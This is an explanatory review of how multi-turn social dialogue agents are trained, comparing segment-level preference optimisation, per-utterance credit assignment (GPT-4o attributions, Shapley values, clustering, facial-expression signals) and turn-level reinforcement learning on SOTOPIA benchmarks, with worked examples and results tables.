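
When a conversation is longer, someone has to decide how much of it to include in each pair. *SDPO* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two acquaintances, Isabelle and Amara, planning a weekend. Isabelle wants to go camping, and Amara wants to avoid it. Isabelle suggests a camping trip, and Amara proposes a local park instead. Isabelle insists that camping has a unique charm and offers to look for a nearby campsite. Amara counters with a hotel, Isabelle agrees, and the judge gives Isabelle a goal score of 2.

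In a better version, Isabelle accepts the park idea and suggests an easy one-night camping trip later, to see whether Amara likes camping. Amara becomes curious, and Isabelle offers to research parks and campsites. Her goal score is now 6, and her relationship score rises from 2 to 3.

Ordinary DPO would compare only Isabelle's two replies to the park idea. The policy might learn to make the concession without learning how to follow it up. Kong and colleagues checked this by tracking the probabilities of later turns during training. For turns after the first, DPO had almost no effect on how strongly the policy favoured the better version in the pair.

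Two earlier methods, ETO and DMPO, compare whole conversations that start from scratch. Training on these comparisons makes Isabelle's harmless opening line less likely just because the conversation later went badly. Amara may also behave differently in the two conversations, so the higher score may be due more to her than to Isabelle. Whole conversations also yield fewer comparisons. *Playpen* (2025), which trained models on conversational games with a clear success or failure, built about 86,000 pairs of single turns but only about 10,000 pairs of whole conversations.

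SDPO, short for segment-level direct preference optimisation, compares a stretch of conversation between these two extremes. Kong and colleagues first cloned GPT-4-turbo's behaviour into an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The cloned model then talked with itself and with GPT-4o, and any conversation with a goal score below 7 became a candidate for correction. They turned these candidates into pairs in three steps:

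1. GPT-4o picked out a faulty turn, meaning one that mattered for the goal and left room for a better result. In the camping conversation, this was Isabelle's reply to the park idea.
2. The model continued the conversation five times from just before that turn. The researchers kept the best continuation if its goal or relationship score beat the original's, and otherwise dropped the conversation.
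3. GPT-4o chose the part of the better continuation that had raised the scores, starting at the replaced turn. The researchers paired it with an equally long part of the original.

This produced 1,019 pairs. About 78 per cent of the faulty turns were the first or third turn of the conversation, and 89 per cent of the segments were three turns long, with two utterances by the policy and one by its partner. Three of the researchers checked GPT-4o's choices in 40 pairs. On average, they judged 68 per cent of its choices of faulty turn and 63 per cent of its choices of segment to be correct, and about 5 per cent of each to be wrong. They found the remaining choices reasonable but could not tell whether they were the best ones.

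The loss adds up the DPO terms for the policy's utterances in the segment:

$$L_{\text{SDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t=e}^{e+k}\big[\beta\log\rho(y^w_t)-\beta\log\rho(y^l_t)\big]\Big).$$

Here $e$ is the faulty turn and $e+k$ is the end of the segment. Both probabilities in $\rho(y_t)$ now depend on $h_t$, the policy's entire input when it produces utterance $y_t$. The partner's utterances appear in $h_t$, but the policy isn't trained to produce them. With $k=0$, the formula is ordinary DPO.

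The equal lengths are meant to make $Z$ cancel. In DPO, it cancels because both responses share the same history, but here the two conversations have different histories after the faulty turn. Kong and colleagues therefore base their derivation on the probability that a policy reaches a particular history and then produces a particular utterance. This gives one constant $Z$ for all histories. Each utterance adds one $\beta\log Z$ to its side, so these terms cancel if both sides have the same number of utterances.

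The argument for the rest of the loss is less rigorous than the paper suggests. The probability of reaching the second utterance already includes the probability of the first, so a strict derivation would count the first utterance twice, but the published loss counts each utterance once. Experiments give better support for using segments of equal length. Training broke down when the worse segment had three turns and the better one had one, and again when the worse had five and the better had three.

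### Results of the segment method

The table gives the goal scores from GPT-4o, which served as the judge. Every method below the second row started from the cloned model.

| Model | All scenarios, self-play | All scenarios, with GPT-4o | SOTOPIA-hard, self-play | SOTOPIA-hard, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.24 | 7.70 | 4.94 | 6.17 |
| Behaviour cloning | 7.81 | 7.53 | 6.51 | 5.71 |
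| Imitating the better conversations | 7.76 | 7.65 | 6.36 | 5.61 |
| DPO (one turn) | 7.95 | 7.80 | 6.69 | 6.37 |
| ETO (whole conversation) | 8.29 | 8.02 | 6.40 | 6.47 |
| DMPO (whole conversation) | 8.28 | 8.00 | 6.67 | 5.90 |
| SDPO (segment) | 8.56 | 8.13 | 7.10 | 6.69 |
| GPT-4o | 7.90 | 7.90 | 6.10 | 6.10 |

The third row is the most informative about filtering. There, the model only learned to imitate the better conversations from SDPO's pairs, and it barely improved over cloning. Training on the same conversations alongside the worse versions raised the self-play score by 0.75 points. After cloning, the contrast with failed attempts seems to matter more than additional good examples.

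Cloning also made the model worse when its partner was GPT-4o. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the cloned model becoming too easy to persuade, much as Lewis and colleagues' imitation model compromised too readily. SDPO then raised the model's performance above its level before cloning.

Better examples did not always produce a better model. Conversations sampled from scratch scored higher than those resampled from the faulty turn (8.78 versus 8.62 for the best of five), but the methods that trained on the from-scratch conversations did worse. Using GPT-4-turbo to write the better continuations also gave a lower self-play score than using the model's own (8.11 versus 8.42). The model assigned much lower probability to GPT-4-turbo's utterances than to its own, which may have made them harder to learn from.

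Most of SDPO's advantage over DPO came from comparing more than one turn. Fixing every segment at three turns gave a score of 8.40 in self-play, and letting GPT-4o choose the length raised it to 8.56. When the model talked with GPT-4o instead of itself, choosing the length this way added only 0.03.

SDPO also made the model wordier, increasing its output from about 380 words per conversation to about 530. A judge might like longer answers, so the researchers stopped conversations after ten of the model's turns to bring the length close to that of the whole-conversation methods. SDPO still scored higher. The result still depends on GPT-4o in another way, because it chose the faulty turns and segments and also scored the final test.

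SDPO's lead is less secure outside the main comparison. On SOTOPIA-hard with GPT-4o-mini as the partner, SDPO and ETO both scored 5.20 and DPO scored 5.18. In the *SocialRL* experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with SDPO and tested it on 259 scenarios from *SOTOPIA-π*. The model achieved 43.9 per cent of its goals on average, compared with 47.4 per cent for behaviour cloning. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, but the result gives some reason to doubt that SDPO's gains carry over to other models and tests.

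### Limits of a fixed set of conversations

*SOTOPIA-π* and SDPO both collect conversations before the update and then train on that fixed set, so the developer doesn't have to generate and score new ones after every change to the policy. But as the policy changes, the data stop matching what it would do. If Mia's policy learns to offer to take turns with the blanket straight away, the fixed set may contain few examples of how William responds to such an early offer or of what she should say next.

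A survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), describes this as the main weakness of training on fixed comparisons. The method mostly shifts probability among kinds of behaviour the model already shows, and the model can learn only from the comparisons someone collected. A developer can collect a new set and train again, as *SOTOPIA-π* did once after cloning, but the model still can't learn from the effects of its changes within a round.

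In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) show how much training on new replies can add to cloning. They trained two cloned models further with GRPO, which samples and scores new replies throughout training. In self-play on SOTOPIA-hard, the goal scores rose from 7.14 to 7.44 for Qwen and from 7.21 to 7.59 for Llama. With GPT-4o as the partner, the gains were only 0.05 and 0.16. The conversations leading up to the new replies still came from a fixed collection, so the training did not cover how a conversation continued after them.

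*DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers both options for models that play fictional characters. One version resembles SDPO but doesn't first look for a faulty turn. It compares ten-turn segments that continue the same conversation. The other version uses the current policy to generate several new conversations, scores each as a whole, and gives all the character's words in a conversation the same advantage.

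*SOTOPIA-π* trains the model equally on every utterance in a kept conversation. If Mia insults William and he shares the blanket anyway, the model learns the insult along with the offer that persuaded him. New conversations alone would not show which utterances made a conversation go well.

SDPO narrows the credit to a few utterances, but a better continuation doesn't prove that the replaced turn was at fault. Suppose the original turn was fine and the conversation failed because William was stubborn. If each new continuation has a 30 per cent chance of scoring at least 7, the best of five will reach 7 about 83 per cent of the time, since $1-0.7^5\approx0.83$. The method would then treat a good turn as a mistake, and its only safeguard against this is GPT-4o's judgement of which turn was faulty.

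## Dividing a conversation's score among its utterances

A judge scores a whole conversation, but reinforcement learning has to change the probabilities of particular utterances. If Mia gets a 9 for persuading William to share the blanket, the reason could be her offer to take turns, an earlier remark that put him in a good mood, or his good nature. Working out how much each utterance contributed is the credit assignment problem. SDPO avoids part of this problem by training on a few selected utterances. SOTOPIA-RL, a method by Yu and colleagues, instead gives every utterance its own process reward.

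### Rating utterances after the conversation ends

Yu and colleagues started with conversations in which two copies of GPT-4o played out 100 training scenarios from *SOTOPIA-π*. GPT-4o gave each speaker a goal score $G$ for the finished conversation. It then read the transcript again and rated how much each of the speaker's utterances had mattered to the goal, from 0 for no impact to 3 for a significant impact. The researchers told it to give lower ratings when the partner had reacted coolly, and no more than 1 once the speaker had already achieved the goal. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, this rating is the utterance's attribution $A_t$, and the reward is

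$$r_t = G\,A_t.$$

An important utterance therefore earns more in a conversation that went well than in one that failed. Neither number can be negative, so an insult that nearly made Mia lose the blanket earns 0, the same as a harmless goodnight.

Suppose Mia scored 9 and spoke three times. Offering to take turns has an attribution of 1, sympathising with William about the cold has 0.5, and saying goodnight has 0. Yu and colleagues compared their rule, which they call direct attribution, with three others.

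| Rule | Offer | Sympathy | Goodnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: multiply the score by each attribution | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Uniform: give every utterance the full score | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Scaled: divide the score in proportion to the attributions | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Singular: give the full score to the most important utterance | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's appendix defines the uniform rule differently, as an equal share for each utterance, which would be 3 here.

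Under the scaled rule, an utterance's reward depends on how many other important utterances the conversation contains. If all three of Mia's utterances had been equally important, each would have earned 3. If only one had been important, it would have earned 9. Direct attribution would give each important utterance 9 in both cases.

### Combining three rewards

GPT-4o also rated the utterances for their effect on the relationship and on the knowledge the speaker gained. Yu and colleagues left out most of SOTOPIA's other dimensions because they considered them too specific to particular tasks. They rescaled the rewards for each dimension $d$ to between 0 and 1 and averaged them:

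$$r_t=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{d}\frac{r_{t,d}-\min_d}{\max_d-\min_d}.$$

According to the paper's text, the minimum and maximum in this formula are taken over the whole dataset, although the notation could also mean that they are taken within each conversation. If the dataset's range is 0 to 10, Mia's goal rewards of 9, 4.5 and 0 become 0.9, 0.45 and 0. In a failed conversation with a goal score of 3, the same attributions give rewards of 3, 1.5 and 0, which become 0.3, 0.15 and 0, so the outcome still affects the rewards. If each conversation were scaled by its own minimum and maximum, both sets of rewards would become 1, 0.5 and 0. $G$ would cancel out, and the policy would learn as much from failures as from successes.

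When the relationship score is negative, the published formula can give an insult a higher reward than a kind remark. If the score is −2 and Mia's kindest remark has an attribution of 1, the remark earns −2, while an insult with an attribution of 0 earns 0. This probably doesn't happen often, because two copies of GPT-4o rarely damage a friendship, but it would matter in training on more hostile conversations.

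### From ratings to a trained policy

Yu and colleagues then trained their reward model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to predict this combined reward from the history, the speaker's goal and the utterance. Training minimised the squared error, so the model's best prediction for cases it can't tell apart is their average reward. For example, if offers to take turns received 0.9 in half the conversations and 0.3 in the other half, and the model can't distinguish the two halves, it learns to predict 0.6. The model can therefore use the ratings of many finished conversations to estimate what is likely to work in a new one.

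The researchers trained the policy, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, first to imitate GPT-4o and then with GRPO. They split conversations into turns. At each turn, the policy generated 16 versions of the next utterance and the reward model scored them. No partner replied to these utterances, so the policy could learn to prepare for later turns only to the extent that the reward model scored good preparation highly.

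### What each part of the reward contributed

The table shows results on SOTOPIA-hard, with the cloned model as the partner and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Reward | Rule | Goal score | Relationship | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cloning only) | – | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 |
| Goal | Uniform | 5.61 | 1.84 | 4.14 |
| Goal | Singular | 6.64 | 2.74 | 4.93 |
| Goal | Scaled | 6.74 | 1.82 | 3.83 |
| Goal | Direct | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 |
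| Relationship | Direct | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 |
| Knowledge | Direct | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 |
| All three | Direct | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 |

With the goal reward, only direct attribution improved on cloning, and the uniform rule lowered the score by more than a point. The drop is likely due to how the uniform rule interacts with GRPO. The final score depends heavily on the scenario and the partner, which are the same for all 16 versions of an utterance. A reward model trained on uniform scores may therefore learn to predict how easy the situation is but learn little about the utterance. Its predictions for the 16 versions would then differ only slightly, mostly because of error, and GRPO would magnify those differences by dividing by their standard deviation.

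Rewarding utterances for their effect on the relationship raised the goal score as much as rewarding them for the goal did. Combining all three rewards added another 0.6 points. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a more robust reward model, since the three ratings overlap but each captures something different. To check whether the benefit came merely from a finer-grained number, they also tried rating utterances on a ten-point scale, which lowered the goal score from 6.74 to 6.44.

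The gain from combining rewards, however, depends on weighting them equally. When the researchers doubled the weight of any one of the three, the goal score fell to between 7.05 and 7.41, about what the goal reward alone achieved. Adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered it to 6.30, below the score from cloning. These results undercut their description of the simple average as a robust choice, since changing one weight removed most of its benefit.

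The combined reward also lowered the judge's score for keeping secrets. Over all 90 scenarios, the score fell from −0.09 after cloning to −0.61, and to as low as −1.31 with unequal weights. None of the single rewards caused a comparable drop. The average length of the policy's utterances also rose, from 37 words after cloning to 77.

The policy also did much better when GPT-4o could see the end of the conversation while rating each utterance. It scored 7.81 with those ratings, but 6.69, slightly worse than cloning, when GPT-4o saw only the preceding history. The reward model never sees the ending, so the difference must come from the ratings used to train it. Seeing the ending lets GPT-4o take into account how the partner responded, rather than relying only on its opinion of what ought to work.

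GPT-4o's ratings of individual utterances resemble people's. Four people rated the utterances in 20 conversations. Their ratings had correlations of 0.64 to 0.77 with GPT-4o's and 0.72 to 0.93 with one another's.

Another test casts doubt on the explanation that the combined reward produces a better reward model. The researchers had the cloned model write several candidates for each utterance and used a reward model to pick one, without any reinforcement learning. Picking with the combined reward model scored 6.85, compared with 7.20 for the model trained on scaled goal rewards. If the combined model were better at recognising good utterances, it should have done well here too. Its advantage seems to arise while the policy is being trained, perhaps because the policy can't exploit it as easily, but the experiments don't establish this.

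### Learning from GPT-4o's judgement

With GPT-4o as the partner, SOTOPIA-RL scored 7.17 on SOTOPIA-hard, compared with 6.97 when GPT-4o took its place. Over all scenarios, SOTOPIA-RL scored 8.31, slightly below the 8.41 of EPO, which trains a separate model to plan strategies.

Yu and colleagues argue that their method must do more than distil GPT-4o, meaning transfer its abilities to a smaller model, because a policy that only distilled GPT-4o could at best equal it. That limit applies to a policy that perfectly imitates GPT-4o's typical conversations. But GPT-4o also supplied the goal scores and the attributions, and a model can often recognise a better utterance than it usually writes. If GPT-4o would offer to take turns in one conversation out of five but rates that offer highly every time, a policy trained only on its ratings can learn to make the offer every time and so outscore GPT-4o.

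GPT-4o also judged the final test, so the policy had been trained on its judge's preferences, while GPT-4o as a player had not. Yu and colleagues also found gains with other judges and with human raters, which makes it less likely that the policy learned only GPT-4o's quirks. Those gains don't show that it learned something GPT-4o couldn't have taught it. Training a policy on a weaker model's ratings would test that better. The researchers found that ratings from several models, including Qwen2.5-7B, correlated above 0.7 with one another, but that doesn't show that a policy trained on Qwen2.5-7B's ratings would do as well.

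SOTOPIA-RL's lead over GPT-4o is also small. In a separate test in the same paper, with GPT-4o as the partner, the method scored 7.39, so its two scores differ by slightly more than that lead.

### Crediting utterances with Shapley values

GPT-4o's attributions follow no fixed rule for sharing credit, and they describe only the conversation that happened. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, raise both objections and turn to cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group earns together. They treat the speaker's $n$ utterances as members of a group $N$ and let $v(S)$ be the value of having made only the utterances in the set $S$. The Shapley value of utterance $i$ is

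$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is how much utterance $i$ adds to the set's score. The fraction makes the sum an average over every order in which the utterances could be added to the set.

Suppose Mia makes two utterances, an expression of sympathy (A) and an offer to take turns (B). Making neither is worth 0, A alone is worth 2, B alone 4, and both together 9. If A comes first, it adds 2 and B then adds 7. If B comes first, it adds 4 and A then adds 5. Averaged over the two orders, A adds 3.5 and B adds 5.5. Together the utterances are worth 3 more than the sum of their separate values, and the rule splits this extra value equally.

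Shapley values always add up to the group's total gain, $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. Utterances that contribute equally get equal credit, and an utterance that never adds anything gets none. But these guarantees hold for any $v$, even a badly estimated one, so the quality of the reward depends on how well $v$ is estimated.

To estimate $v(S)$, Feng and colleagues rebuild the conversation with only the utterances in $S$ and the partner's replies to them. Two models then continue it to the end, twice, and a judge scores the results, weighting the goal at 0.5, the relationship at 0.3 and knowledge at 0.2. If William is so easy-going that he shares the blanket in nearly every continuation, Mia's offer gets little credit. Running these continuations tests an utterance's effect more directly than asking a model to judge it from the transcript.

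The test is imperfect because a conversation with missing turns may not make sense. For example, William's later replies may refer to the removed offer. The model playing Mia can also make that offer again in the continuation, so the original would appear to add little even if William would never have shared the blanket without an offer.

Testing every set quickly becomes too expensive, since $n$ utterances form $2^n$ sets. Feng and colleagues use KernelSHAP, a method that tests a sample of sets and finds the individual contributions whose sums best match the measured values. They sample $12n+2$ sets, up to a limit of 200, so eight utterances require 98 sets and 196 simulated continuations. A set of $s$ utterances gets the weight

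$$w=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

which is highest for very small and very large sets. With eight utterances, a set of one counts 20 times as much as a set of four.

Feng and colleagues give an example in which Mia wants to finish a level of a video game and her friend Benjamin wants help with a speech. Saying nothing scores 5, and the complete conversation scores 8. They divide the 3-point gain among Mia's utterances: 0.4 for stating what she wants, 0.8 for a first offer of help, 1.5 for a more specific offer to finish in five minutes and then write an outline, and 0.3 for her closing remark.

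They then rescale these values to 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0, using the lowest and highest values in the same conversation. This brings back the problem that Yu and colleagues avoided by using the whole dataset. If every contribution had been a tenth as large, the rescaled rewards would be the same, so the best utterance in a useless conversation would still earn 10. The rewards also no longer add up to the total gain, which was one of the main reasons for using Shapley values.

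With GPT-4o as the partner on SOTOPIA-hard, SAVOIR scored 7.18. Feng and colleagues retrained SOTOPIA-RL with its official code on their own hardware, and it scored 6.68. Yu and colleagues originally reported 7.17 for SOTOPIA-RL, only 0.01 below SAVOIR. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more advanced partner, SAVOIR scored 6.64 and SOTOPIA-RL scored 6.54. SAVOIR's score was about 18 per cent lower again with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

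Feng and colleagues also tested the two parts of SAVOIR separately. Rewarding each utterance with the simulated value of that utterance alone gave a score of 6.89. Using Shapley values without simulations gave 6.96, but this result is hard to interpret. They say this version used the original conversation's final score as the value of every set of utterances. If that were literally true, adding an utterance to a set would never change the value, and every Shapley value would be zero. The experiment must have differed from this description.

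Human ratings provide some evidence that SAVOIR divides credit sensibly. Five expert annotators compared how its reward model and SOTOPIA-RL's divided credit in 14 hard scenarios. They found SAVOIR's division fairer in 67 per cent of comparisons and SOTOPIA-RL's fairer in 16 per cent. They also rated the SAVOIR policy's responses as more strategic, at 4.06 out of 5 compared with 3.41.

### Pooling similar utterances

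Simulating more continuations can show whether an utterance works or was merely lucky, but looking at the outcomes of similar utterances in other conversations takes less computation. *ARIA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages rewards over utterances that appear to have the same intention. For example, Mia might say "let's swap halfway through the night" in one conversation and "you have it first, then me" in another. If such offers received rewards of 8, 2 and 5 in three similar conversations, *ARIA* gives each a reward of 5.

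ARIA first gives each utterance a reward of $\gamma^{T-t}R$, which is the final reward $R$ reduced according to the utterance's distance from the end, much as Lewis and colleagues did for words. A separate model converts each utterance into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups utterances whose numbers are close. ARIA treats two turns as equivalent if their utterances and everything said before them fall into the same sequence of groups. It then averages the rewards of equivalent turns and uses that average as their weight in the policy gradient.

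Yang and colleagues prove that this averaging makes the training signal less noisy. If $C$ is the group a turn belongs to, the variance of the rewards has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid C)\big].$$

Averaging removes the last term, the variation within groups, but it also prevents the policy from learning from real differences between utterances in a group. The proof shows that the resulting error is small if all the utterances in a group have nearly the same rewards and consequences. That is a strong assumption for social conversation, where "could we share, please?" and "share it, you selfish idiot" express much the same intention but can have different consequences.

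The number of groups therefore matters. Using just two groups scored best on standard measures of clustering quality for a negotiation game because the utterances were all so similar. Yang and colleagues instead keep splitting groups until further splits barely change the average rewards. But more groups mean fewer matches, especially late in a conversation. With ten groups, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five utterances, so many late turns may have no matches to average with.

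ARIA improved results by an average of 9.95 per cent across four games. Two involve guessing a hidden word or city, and two involve bargaining and negotiation. These games have clear outcomes, and tone matters less in them than in conversations between friends. This makes them a good test of whether ARIA reduces noise, but a poor test of whether grouping by intention loses something socially important.

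### Dividing a person's rating

The score to be divided can also come from a participant in the conversation. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used 1,656 recorded video calls averaging 31 minutes. After each call, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt during it. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model to give each of a speaker's turns a reward $r_t$ such that the rewards add up to the other person's rating $R$. The loss for one conversation is

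$$L_{\text{rating}}=\Big(R-\sum_t r_t\Big)^2.$$

The rating alone doesn't determine each turn's reward. A rating of 6 over three turns could be split into 2, 2 and 2, or into 10, −2 and −2, and the loss is zero either way. In practice, the reward model gave almost every turn a similar reward.

Their method, GELI, therefore adds a clue from the video. A turn gets a target $f_t$ of 1 if a classifier detects a positive expression on the listener's face in response, and 0 otherwise. The full loss is

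$$L=\lambda L_{\text{rating}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{face}},$$

where $L_{\text{face}}$ is the average of $(f_t-r_t)^2$ and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The reward model itself reads only text, so it learns which words tend to precede a smile and doesn't need a camera afterwards. It predicted ratings moderately well, with a squared error 28 per cent lower than that of always guessing the average.

Lee and colleagues then used PPO to train Llama 2 with this reward. Crowd workers read excerpts from the calls, each followed by several possible replies, and marked which replies met various criteria. The table shows how often they chose each reply.

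| Source of the reply | Positive | Would use again | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 26.7% | 28.0% | 80.3% |
| Trained with the rating only | 16.3% | 11.3% | 69.0% |
| Trained with facial expressions only | 25.3% | 26.0% | 90.0% |
| Trained with both (GELI) | 44.3% | 41.7% | 80.7% |
| The person in the call | 16.3% | 17.3% | 85.3% |

Training Llama 2 with the rating alone made it worse, much as the uniform rule did in SOTOPIA-RL. Combining the rating with facial expressions clearly improved it. However, the crowd workers judged single written replies, not how they felt after a conversation with the model. They also preferred GELI's replies to what people had actually said in the calls, even though the participants often enjoyed those calls. Transcribed speech is full of "yeah" and "uh huh", so the workers probably favoured polished writing.

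GELI depends on a hand-written rule that scores a positive expression as 1, and it ignores the listener's voice. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces this rule with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The model receives the transcript and the listener's rating, and divides the rating among the speaker's utterances. The shares must add up to the rating, but individual shares can be negative, so an insult can score lower than saying goodnight. In one version, the transcript also includes written descriptions of the listener's pitch, loudness, gaze, nods, smiles and facial emotions. A smaller reward model then learns to predict the shares from the text alone, as in SOTOPIA-RL.

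In human evaluations, both versions beat earlier methods of dividing a rating, including GELI. The version that included the listener's reactions made the largest gains on emotional and social measures. This suggests that a language model can interpret a smile or a flat voice in context better than a fixed rule can.

A listener's rating and a goal score measure different kinds of success. If William rated his conversation with Mia, her most rewarded utterance might be the one where she told him to keep the blanket.

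## Optimising whole conversations with reinforcement learning

An utterance that does little for a speaker's goal immediately can still be the best thing to say. Suppose Mia can either propose sharing the blanket straight away or first ask William what bothers him about sharing. William accepts the proposal 40 per cent of the time. The question gets her no closer to the blanket, but it reveals that he dislikes sleeping close to other people. She can then offer to take turns, which he accepts 70 per cent of the time. A policy that learns from one exchange at a time may never discover that the question is better.

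*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with requests for help. A model trained on single replies tries to resolve the request at once by putting as much information as it can into its answer, whereas one trained on complete conversations can first ask what the person needs.

SOTOPIA-RL partly avoids this problem because GPT-4o rates each utterance knowing how the conversation ended. But its rating of a question reflects how GPT-4o followed up on it in the training data. If the policy can't follow up as well, the question is less useful than its rating implies. A policy that plays out whole conversations during training can learn both to ask the question and to use the answer.

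### Calculating an advantage for each turn

PPO's value network predicts $V(s_t)$, the total reward still to come when the conversation is in state $s_t$. If the prediction rises after Mia speaks and William replies, the exchange went better than expected. The size of the surprise is

$$\delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the utterance and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. After the last turn, $V$ is zero. Generalised advantage estimation, the standard method in PPO, adds the surprises from later turns:

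$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda A_{t+1}.$$

Suppose Mia speaks three times and receives a single reward of 1 at the end. The value network predicts 0.5 before her first utterance, 0.4 before her second and 0.7 before her third. The calculation uses $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$ and works backwards from the last row of the table.

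| Utterance | Value before | Surprise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what bothers William | 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.585 ≈ 0.456 |
| Offers to take turns | 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.585 |
| Settles who goes first | 0.7 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0.3 |

William answered the question curtly, so the predicted value fell. The question still gets a positive advantage because the conversation ended well. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the method relies on the value network. With $\lambda=0$, the question's advantage would be −0.1, so training would discourage it. With $\lambda=1$, the advantage would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which includes the effect of any luck Mia had later.

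One good ending doesn't prove that the question helped. But if the value network is accurate, the later surprises average out to zero over many conversations, leaving the effect of the question.

ArCHer applied this idea to language models at two levels. One network learns the value of a state, and another learns the value of making a particular utterance in that state. Subtracting the first value from the second gives the utterance's advantage, which the policy receives as a reward when it finishes the utterance. Like SOTOPIA-RL's reward model, ArCHer can therefore score a new utterance without a reply from the partner, but its networks learn from the policy's own conversations.

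ArCHer can also reuse old conversations, whereas PPO discards them after each update. In a game of Twenty Questions, PPO that treated each token as a separate step needed more than 100,000 samples to reach a score that ArCHer reached with fewer than 1,000. Zhou and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, estimating advantages token by token multiplies the error by $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in an utterance. This factor is 7.6 for 64 tokens and $\gamma=0.95$. They tested ArCHer on guessing games, a text adventure and online shopping, but not on social conversation.

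### SocialRL's process rewards

SocialRL, published in September 2026, uses PPO with turn-level advantages, so all the tokens in an utterance share one advantage. It also adds a process reward for every utterance. Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are 0.95, so a prediction error ten turns later still contributes about 36 per cent of its size to an utterance's advantage. Training ran for 100 rounds, with four conversations per round in each of 265 scenarios, or about 106,000 conversations in total.

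A reward model, Qwen3.5-35B, assesses each utterance on six dimensions.

| Dimension | What the reward model checks |
|---|---|
| Goal advancement | Does the utterance bring the speaker closer to its own goal? |
| Strategic positioning | Does the tactic suit the moment, such as holding firm or making a concrete offer? |
| Relational attunement | Does it respect the other person's feelings and dignity? |
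| Persona consistency | Does it fit the speaker's character? |
| Contextual coherence | Does it follow from what came before, without repetition or contradiction? |
| Turn quality | Is it concise, natural and suited to this stage of the conversation? |

For each dimension, the reward model generates two to four yes-or-no criteria specific to that moment. One criterion for Mia's offer might be whether she acknowledges that William is cold. The score for a dimension is the share of its criteria that the utterance meets. Wang and colleagues chose this format because they consider yes-or-no judgements more stable than ratings on an abstract scale.

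The reward model also decides whether the conversation is in its early, middle or late stage and sets the weights to match. Early on, it favours coherence, character and rapport. In the middle, it favours the goal and strategy, and near the end it balances reaching a conclusion with preserving the relationship. The weights $w_{t,i}$ add up to 1, and none may exceed 0.5. With $q_{t,i}$ as the score for dimension $i$, the reward is

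$$R_t=0.3\sum_{i=1}^{6}w_{t,i}\,q_{t,i}\;+\;\begin{cases}R_{\text{outcome}} & \text{at the final turn}\\ 0 & \text{before it.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose Mia's offer meets half of the criteria for strategic positioning, half of those for turn quality, and all of the other criteria. The weights, in the table's order, are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.1, so the weighted score is 0.85 and the reward is 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255. If the offer also ends the conversation with an outcome reward of 1, the total reward is 1.255.

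Process rewards are never negative, so each extra turn adds to the total. If every utterance earned 0.255, the discounted return at the start of the conversation would be 1.97 for success on the fifth turn and 2.68 for success on the tenth. The formula therefore rewards delay, although the turn-quality criteria discourage stalling and may offset this.

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with turn-level rewards. They train a model to care for simulated dementia patients. After each reply, the simulator labels the patient's behaviour, and fixed rules convert the labels into a distress level $D_t$ from 0 to 3. The reward for each turn is the drop in distress, $D_{t-1}-D_t$. If a patient's distress falls from 3 to 1, the rewards add up to 2 whether the conversation takes four turns or ten. The model is also not penalised for the patient's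 initial distress.

### SocialRL's results

The table shows average results on the 259 test scenarios from *SOTOPIA-π* with four partner models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-35B and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The policy is Qwen2.5-7B in every row except the last. Goal achievement is the percentage of the speaker's goals that a judge rated as clearly achieved. Relationship change measures how much the partner's opinion of the speaker improved, on a scale from −100 to 100.

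| Method | Goal achievement | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.3 | 31.1 |
| ArCHer | 41.6 | 29.4 |
| SDPO | 43.9 | 31.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 47.4 | 29.2 |
| SOTOPIA-RL | 48.6 | 26.0 |
| SocialRL | 52.3 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.0 | 38.8 |

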